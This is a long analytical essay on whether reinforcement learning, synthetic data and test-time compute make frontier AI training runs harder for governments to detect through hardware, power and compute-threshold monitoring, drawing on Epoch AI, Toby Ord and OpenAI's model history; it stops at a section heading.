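# Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and test-time compute: do they make frontier AI training harder to detect?

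## How large training runs are noticed, and what reinforcement learning changes

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights on an enormous amount of text, using specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 ("chips" from here on). The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take so many operations to train that only a few companies can pay for the hardware. People who want governments or treaty bodies to oversee advanced AI have therefore often proposed monitoring the hardware.

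Most of these proposals were developed with pretraining in mind. This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress with other methods. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also train on synthetic data, which are examples produced by a model, and let finished models run longer on each question. All three methods consist largely of inference, which is running a model without changing its weights and can happen in many places at once. Whether this makes frontier training harder to detect depends on how each method uses chips.

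### Why pretraining sits in one place

Pretraining proceeds in batches of text. The software divides each batch among the chips, and each chip computes a gradient, which indicates how the weights should change to predict its share better. The chips then pool their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update before the next batch begins.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, considers a hypothetical run of 100 days, roughly as long as those behind Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3. The run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves just under five seconds for each. Traffic inside a site is denser still, because developers also split single layers and even single matrix multiplications over several chips. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the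 AI policy news outlet Transformer, describes chips that update each other several times a second.

Ordinary internet connections are too slow to carry the gradients of a frontier model during training. Epoch AI calculates that a business line of 10 gigabits per second could pass on the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in just under a second, but Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, more than 3,500 times as many. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips in five buildings and a combined power supply of 150 megawatts (MW). A dedicated network connects each chip to the others at 800 gigabits per second. Meta's engineers planned the power supply around pretraining because no other job uses as many chips at once or has such strict power requirements.

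A large training run does not physically have to take place at a single site. Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen the run by at most five days. Epoch AI also reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia has tried training a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Still, it expects companies to prefer one campus for as long as they can get enough power there. With multiple sites, long links add points of failure, scheduling is harder, and each jurisdiction requires its own permits. A single campus can also run future training methods, even if they need more communication.

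For monitoring, the size of those 23 sites matters more than their number. Each would draw on a gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, so the smallest would be about twice the size of the Meta site. Splitting a pretraining run this way produces more large sites, and an observer who can find one can probably find several.

### What the concentration exposes

A site of this kind is hard to hide because it needs large buildings, a large power supply and tens of thousands of chips, which its owner has to buy. A developer who rents computing power instead leaves records with a cloud company. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could handle a frontier training run, even when several locations are counted together, so there are few companies to monitor.

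These facts lead naturally to single-site detection, which means monitoring for one large cluster in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data centres as the usual "prime target" of compute governance, but argues for tracking the chips themselves, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, too little to reveal a secret site, and a developer might combine many clusters of that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite images, supplier records and inspections among the ways to find hidden clusters, but acknowledges that they are harder to find when training is spread over many small ones.

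### One step of reinforcement learning

RL starts with a base model that is already trained. It usually runs on two groups of chips, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "learners" and "actors". The learners, or trainer, compute changes to the weights. The actors generate rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task.

1. The trainer sends the current weights to the generating chips. The volume of data equals the size of the model, and it flows in one direction.
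2. The generating chips produce rollouts, usually several for each task. This is inference and nothing else. A copy of the model may occupy several chips, which need fast links to one another, but separate copies have nothing to exchange and can run in separate buildings.
3. A program scores the rollouts. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs unit tests. Where a second model does the judging, scoring is inference too. *RollPacker* (2025) puts scoring, together with a comparison pass through a reference model, at typically less than 15% of training time.
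4. The trainer computes the update. Its chips process the rollouts, calculate gradients and pool them, just as in pretraining, so a large trainer needs the same fast links.
5. The trainer sends out the new weights. This is weight synchronisation, and it opens the next step.

The arithmetic of the update explains why several attempts per task are useful. In GRPO, a common method, the trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

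advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four attempts is right and scores 1, while the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to learning, even though the chips still had to generate it.

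In RL, how fast the link between the trainer and the generating chips must be depends on the length of a training step. A model of 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 1.1 terabits, which the 10-gigabit line mentioned above would carry in a little under two minutes. That would be far too slow for pretraining, with an update every five seconds. But *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which reports RL on machine-learning engineering tasks, gives a mean step of 50.8 minutes in its faster configuration, so a two-minute transfer would hardly matter. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports generation phases from half a minute to about eleven minutes on different tasks, and at the short end of that range the transfer would take longer than the generation. Asynchronous RL, in which rollouts come from slightly outdated weights, loosens the constraint further, and Lambert expects it to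 make training across several data centres easier. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI was more cautious, telling Transformer that RL needs fewer exchanges between chips but that researchers did not yet understand the paradigm well.

### Why the load comes in bursts

Generation takes up most of each step, between 50% and 76% in the workloads of Gholipour and colleagues. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token, so memory bandwidth sets the speed and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. The trainer processes tokens in parallel and needs high arithmetic throughput instead. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) presents this difference as the background to systems that run the two stages on separate pools of chips.

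Attempts also vary widely in length. On one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the median request took 5 seconds, while one in a hundred took 86 seconds or more. In a synchronous system, the update can't start until the last attempt finishes, so groups of chips that finish early sit idle. Across the workloads, this idle time made up 17% to 57% of the generation phase. Individual chips can be idle for longer. In one step that *History Rhymes* (2025) examines, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase.

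Tools and tests also cause waiting. A model learning to write software has to run its code, and its chip may sit idle until the result comes back. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a training framework for models that use software tools, raised output from 147 to 410 tokens per second by running more attempts at once, so that some could generate while others waited for a tool or a test environment. In *Frontis-MA1*, the mean step time fell from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes once attempts no longer had to wait for the slowest test job in the batch.

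Asynchronous RL does not necessarily remove the bursts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) comes close to claiming that it does, describing a system in which generation runs continuously except when installing new weights. But Gholipour and colleagues found that idle time among the generating chips rose from 17% to about 27% as they allowed rollouts to become more outdated. The trainer no longer waited for slow attempts, but the extra requests piled up on some generating chips while others had none. Their system assigned each request permanently to one of four inference engines, so crude scheduling may partly explain the figure, and it may not hold for a cluster of thousands of chips.

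### Synthetic data and test-time compute

Two further workloads consist of inference. To make synthetic data, a developer runs a model over many prompts, filters the output and stores the useful results. The generating site doesn't need updated weights during this work, so it needs no live connection to the site that later trains on the data, and the two jobs can be months apart. Epoch AI expects synthetic data and rollouts to take up much of the computation in future clusters, and notes that both are easier to divide than pretraining.

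Test-time compute is the computation a model does when someone uses it for a task. Lambert calls the technique inference-time scaling and gives longer chains of reasoning and repeated sampling of answers as examples. Training doesn't have to follow, but on the chip, generating a long answer for a customer is almost the same operation as generating a rollout in RL, and the same software often handles both. The difference is whether someone then scores the text and trains on it.

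### Counting the computation

For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training computation is approximately C = 6PD, where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about four. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this formula for developers who have to report their computation. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

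Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, P should count only the parameters that a token activates, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The formula also leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. In the Beam pretraining run, that was about 2% of the total.

Generating a token requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 × P FLOP. If the trainer then uses every generated token once, at 6 × P, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP in RL. Discarded attempts and judging models raise that share. Generation can take more than half of the time even with perhaps a quarter of the FLOP, so FLOP alone is a poor guide to how much hardware an RL run occupies.

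Utilisation supplies the missing piece. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves, and it turns FLOP into chip-hours:

chip-hours = C / (H × U × 3,600)

H is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) set H at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed. They assume U is 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL.

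Measurements support the first range. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% utilisation, or 18% counting restarts, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% with peaks of 31%. The RL range has weaker support. Denain and Wu justify it only on the general grounds that inference achieves lower utilisation than training, and their appendix gives a different range, 0.01 to 0.10. The table applies all three to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

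| Workload and assumed utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 0.15 to 0.35 | 8 to 19 million | 3,300 to 7,800 |
| RL, 0.05 to 0.20 (main text) | 14 to 56 million | 5,900 to 23,400 |
| RL, 0.01 to 0.10 (appendix) | 28 to 281 million | 11,700 to 117,000 |

RL needs more hardware per FLOP than pretraining, so in that respect it leaves more to find. But the hardware doesn't have to be in one place, which makes it harder for an observer to spot. An observer who counts chips and assumes pretraining's utilisation will also overestimate the FLOP of an RL run, by up to seven times using the extreme values in the first two rows.

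### Four questions about detection

Talk of a "detectable" training run often merges four questions, which can have different answers for the same run.

One possible sign of a large training run is the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Near the bottom of that range, a data centre's power draw looks much like that of a hospital, a hotel or a cold store. A large site also doesn't necessarily host a large training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models accounted for only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

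A training run can use a large amount of computation without a large site, because it can run for longer or be spread across several sites. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by the figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, the pretraining run in the table needs a site of only 4 to 9 MW. That is a small fraction of the Meta campus's power, yet the run reaches the EU's threshold. Runs at today's frontier are far larger, but their total computation still depends on the number of chips, their speed, the duration and the utilisation. A photograph of a building can at best help estimate the number of chips.

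An observer might also recognise pretraining from its power use, which follows a regular pattern because all the chips compute and then exchange gradients at the same moment. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) also describes a regular pattern, though with a brief spike in power during the exchange instead of a drop, and adds that several campuses working on one job would all show it at once. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), readings from a meter on a site's power supply could usually be used to distinguish synchronous training from the inference that an operator had declared. The network traffic itself stays inside the building, as *How to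 Catch a GPU* points out.

In an RL run, the chips that update the model pool gradients, so they should show some version of this rhythm. A site that holds only the chips that generate outputs should look much more like one that serves customers, because those chips do not pool gradients. A synchronous run also has a slower cycle, as generation and updates alternate, but asynchronous RL blurs it.

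Whether a run crosses a legal threshold depends on what the law counts, and an outside observer may see none of it. The *EngGPT2* developers had the logs they needed to add up every phase of their training. Their total was 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which they concluded was well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded examples, but excludes publicly accessible synthetic data. Two data centres could therefore run the same model on the same prompts and draw the same power, while only one added to a regulated total.

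## OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5: gains without a larger pretraining run

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when its models still answered without working through a problem first. On 12 September 2024 it announced o1, its first reasoning model, trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024, followed by o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

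Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o, and about two-thirds of that gain came with o1.

| Model | Release | Capabilities Index | Epoch AI's estimate of training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | no figure |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | no figure |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | about 5 × 10²⁵ |

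Training computation barely grew over the same 15 months, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵, which is too wide to work out how much RL GPT-5 received by subtracting GPT-4o's figure from GPT-5's. The index scores for reasoning models are measured with their long chains of thought, so part of the gain comes from test-time compute.

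OpenAI did carry out a larger pretraining run in this period. It produced GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts it above 10²⁶ FLOP, at least twice the total for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best model six months later. An older Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with low precision. An error of 2.2 times would be enough to reconcile the two figures, and by either figure GPT-4.5 used more computation than GPT-5. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, so OpenAI had to use several.

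### Did the models share a base?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 are all built on GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of progress at OpenAI (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). Kourabi and Patel state this as fact and cite no evidence for it at that point. If all three models do start from GPT-4o, OpenAI did the expensive pretraining once, before any of these gains.

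Other accounts are consistent with the claim but don't establish it. Epoch AI says only that o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, so their base could be newer. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies in its title that GPT-5 had no fully retrained base of its own, but does not identify the base it used. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, also for SemiAnalysis, call GPT-5.5 the first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5, but add that "garlic doesn't count". Garlic appears to be a codename for another OpenAI model, so OpenAI may have done some pretraining in between. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is another possible base for GPT-5.

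The shared base is plausible but unproven. The argument about detection doesn't depend on it, because Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 includes pretraining. If that estimate is roughly right, pretraining GPT-5's base took no more than about that much compute, whether or not the base was GPT-4o's.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that a developer might use a larger model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one, which raises the question of whether the larger model's training should count toward the smaller model's training compute. If GPT-4.5 supplied examples for GPT-5, then GPT-5's gains depended on a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI raises this as a general possibility and does not claim that it happened.

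### Why OpenAI used a smaller model

Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold with the same performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training performs like one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that uses the new techniques. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

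OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes longer to generate each rollout, so every experiment needs more time and chips. Good RL tasks also take time to build. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

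These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone counting OpenAI's chips would have seen rapid growth, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

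### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

How long could a developer continue this way? Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper of November 2025, tried to answer that from charts that OpenAI published with its models. The o1 announcement had two panels, both showing accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One panel plotted accuracy against RL computation and the other against inference. Both had a logarithmic horizontal axis covering a factor of about 100, and in both the points lay close to a straight line:

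gain in percentage points = slope × log₁₀(multiple of computation)

On the inference panel, 100 times more computation raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, a slope of 30 points per order of magnitude. On the RL panel, 100 times more computation raised it from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, a 60-point gain from RL takes four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the computation. In general, matching a gain from inference takes the square of the increase in RL computation, so 3 times more inference corresponds to roughly 10 times more RL.

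The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. If the scores rise from 33% to 66%, the slope is 16.5 points per order of magnitude, and the same calculation gives about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart covers a wider range. On another version of AIME, o1 and o3 together climb from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL, a slope of 15.5, which gives about 7,400 times. "Thousands of times" is about as precise as the charts allow, and Ord himself calls 10,000 a rule of thumb.

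Ord also checks whether the rule holds between models. OpenAI used about 10 times as much RL for o3 as for o1, so o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's chart shows roughly that. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens for equal scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Ord notes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this comparison can't test the rule. A better base model or better training data could have produced the same reduction.

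The returns may be poor because RL gives the model little to learn from. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token of pretraining text supplies about 3 bits of information for most of the run. In RL, an attempt that a program marks right or wrong supplies at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. These figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models learn, and giving partial credit could raise the RL figure. A constant disadvantage would also shift the whole line to the right without making its slope shallower. To explain the shallower slope, the information per FLOP would have to keep falling as RL grew, which could happen if the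 attempts became longer.

### Why RL was cheap only while it was small

Ord argues that RL paid off despite scaling this badly because developers started with almost none. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total cost. Once the two stages cost the same, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The table applies this calculation to a base model with GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, using the RL utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 that Denain and Wu assume. The percentages are illustrative because OpenAI has not published its own.

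| RL relative to pretraining | RL computation (FLOP) | Total, with pretraining = 1 | Increase in total from the row above | H100-class chips for a 100-day RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 × 10²³ | 1.01 | | 220 to 890 |
| 10% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 2,200 to 8,900 |
| 100% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 1.8 times | 22,000 to 89,000 |
| 1,000% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 11 | 5.5 times | 220,000 to 890,000 |

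By Ord's rule, the added RL training in each successive row of the table improves the model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens. In the upper rows, that training is well worth its cost to a developer with many customers, because the developer pays for training once but for extra tokens on every query. In the last row, the RL stage alone would take more computation than Epoch AI's lower bound for GPT-4.5.

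In late 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the third row, though a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had. He expected one or two more tenfold increases to be affordable. He combined his rule with outside estimates of how much inference can substitute for pretraining, and calculated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL, which no developer could pay for.

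### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference often seems a better use of computation than more RL. But it advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

One objection is that Ord reads slopes from a small number of points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and such trends often depend on details that OpenAI does not disclose. Ord can partly answer this, because OpenAI later published a version of the o1 chart that shows relative amounts of computation and confirms the factor of 100. But the absolute amounts are still missing, and nearly all the evidence comes from one company.

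Epoch AI's stronger point, to my mind at least as it bears on Ord's forecast, is about efficiency.

 

Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope would change the conclusion, because by Ord's arithmetic, 100 times more RL would then match 100 times more inference. The study used far less computation than o1 or o3, so its result may not apply to them. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and that better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since.

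Earlier models also could not complete some tasks with any amount of inference, so an exchange rate between RL and inference has no meaning for these tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of many long software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. However, Epoch AI concedes that RL makes such tasks possible largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs productively, which is close to Ord's view.

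The two sides also differ on whether long outputs will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Where the saving comes from cheaper tokens, it makes rollouts cheaper too, which would lower the chip counts in the last table.

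### Has pretraining stalled?

Ord writes that pretraining had stalled before RL took over. Whether he is right depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI reports that computation for the very largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation.

People who think pretraining is no longer worthwhile mainly cite GPT-4.5, but *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* disputes their reading of it. It derives a trend from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. It finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend would predict from its tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4. On this view, pretraining still worked, but developers had found cheaper improvements elsewhere.

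Hardware was another limit. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in the GPT series, would take at least 200,000 of them. A 100-day run would need 330,000 to 780,000 GPUs at the utilisation range used earlier for pretraining. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

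Events in 2026 favour those who expected a pause. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and The Next Web and SemiAnalysis both say it was built on new pretraining. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, but does not say how much went to each. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training computation than GPT-4.5 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

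There are few estimates of the split for other developers either. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of pretraining. They think Google raised that share for Gemini 3 but kept it small compared with other leading companies, and they put the share for Alibaba's Qwen at around 5% in early 2026. If they are right, developers of strong models were at very different points in the table above, and one company's share is a poor guide to another's.

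### What an observer could have seen

Someone watching for larger pretraining runs between May 2024 and August 2025 would have had good reason to focus on GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. RL using 1% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute needs only 220 to 890 chips for 100 days, drawing about 1 MW at most, and there are thousands of data centres of that size.

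The base model behind GPT-5 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a developer without such a base, or access to someone else's, could not have followed the same route. From a record of that earlier run, an observer could have learned who had a suitable base, but not how far OpenAI could improve the model over the next year.

RL becomes harder to hide as it grows, though the chips used for generation could be spread across many sites. At parity with pretraining, the RL run in the table draws roughly 27 to 107 MW, and after another tenfold increase it draws 270 to 1,070 MW. If Ord is right about the returns, developers who want large gains must accept runs of this size, return to larger pretraining or pay for more inference. If Epoch AI is right that RL has become much more efficient, a smaller run can produce the same gain, and a developer content to stay behind the frontier could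 avoid notice for longer. The leading companies might still build larger runs, since better returns make extra computation more worthwhile.

GPT-5.5 may be an early case of RL at this scale. OpenAI and Nvidia both said that OpenAI trained it on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, more than the 83,000 at the Meta site described earlier. Kan and colleagues say that this training was RL only and "never achieved that scale", but they don't make clear whether the RL run also fell short of the full cluster. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure of 100,000 GPUs for Astra. Neither figure shows how the work was divided between pretraining and RL, so an observer with a correct chip count would still be unsure which kind of training had taken place.

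## Test-time compute: can a smaller model match a larger one by running longer?

A trained model can get better results by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts, without further training. Ord based an argument about regulation on this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025. He published a softer version of the argument that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, through the Centre for the Governance of AI.

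Ord argues that because inference can run at many locations, developers who use the next few orders of magnitude of computation to run their models will have less need for a single site with its own power plant. A government that tracks the largest data centres will then learn less about which frontier models exist. Ord also expects customer checks by cloud companies and export controls on chips to become less effective, because more companies can supply inference than can host a frontier training run.

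He also worries that a developer could keep a model's training below a legal threshold and then run the model for longer, so that it performs like one above the threshold. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Running a model for longer adds nothing to its training total.

### How much training a longer run replaces

Ord gives a rule of thumb for the exchange:

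effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference than normal. The extra inference is 4 orders of magnitude, and each counts as 0.7 orders of training compute, so the total is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders. That is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he rounds up to 10²⁷. A model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold would perform like one trained with 60 times the threshold.

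The 0.7 is approximate. Ord bases it on research in which ten times more inference had the same effect as between 3 and 10 times more pretraining, or 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. The model in his example reaches 10²⁶ FLOP at 0.5 and 10²⁸ at 1. One of his sources, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), predates reasoning models and covers techniques such as pruning a model or instructing it to reason step by step. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training or inference in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other. They were more optimistic about tasks where a program can easily check each answer and failures do little harm, and thought a user could usefully run six extra orders of magnitude of inference on those.

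Even if longer inference can replace only a modest amount of training compute, it matters for detection. At the utilisation assumed earlier for pretraining, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 330 to 780 chips for 100 days and draws less than 1 MW, so an observer would probably miss it. Longer inference doesn't make that run harder to detect, but it lets someone get more capability from it.

### Ruiloba Portilla's test

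*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked Ord's argument against public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute whose governance team has proposed a treaty with training thresholds. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and training compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

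He used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this separately for models grouped by training compute, in steps of half an order of magnitude.

For models from every half-year Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. With the same number of tokens, models trained with more computation scored higher. Newer models also scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving up to a larger number, but the gain per token showed no steady trend. He concludes that training computation still limits what a model can do, however long it runs, and that thresholds therefore remain useful.

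I'd put less weight on the plateaus than he does.

 

Most points on his curves are different models, so the curves mainly compare models that use few tokens with models that use many, rather than following one model as it runs longer. Some of the flattening may occur because test scores can't exceed 100%. He also left out repeated sampling. For most closed models, the training computation is an outside estimate with wide error bars.

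### Checking the exchange rate

To measure this tradeoff, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. His appendix gives these same results as the source of the 1.4, so the figure looks like a calculation error.

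Ord's rule is consistent with either figure. If one order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of training compute, then cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 orders more inference compute. His full range of 0.5 to 1 gives 1 to 2 orders. The table shows how much more inference compute a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need at each rate, assuming the rate stays constant.

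| Cost in inference of one order of training | To match 10²⁵ FLOP | To match 10²⁶ FLOP | To match 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 orders (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 14 times | 210 times | 3,000 times |
| 1.4 orders (his stated figure) | 25 times | 630 times | 16,000 times |
| 1.43 orders (Ord's rule) | 27 times | 720 times | 19,000 times |
| 1 to 2 orders (Ord's range) | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |

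Ruiloba Portilla writes that the exchange rate and the plateaus together "slightly undermine" Ord's example. The exchange rate alone doesn't undermine it, because by his own token counts, 10,000 times more inference would let a 10²⁴ FLOP model match one of nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than Ord claimed. The two disagree about how far along the table a real model can get before more tokens stop helping, and the GPQA comparison covers only the first step.

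Token counts also overstate how much more computation the smaller model needs. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the computation for each token is proportional to model size when the context is short. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between parameters and data, the model becomes about three times as large. A smaller model that generates 14.4 times as many tokens would then use only about 4.5 times as much computation as the larger one.

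### Two models from the same release

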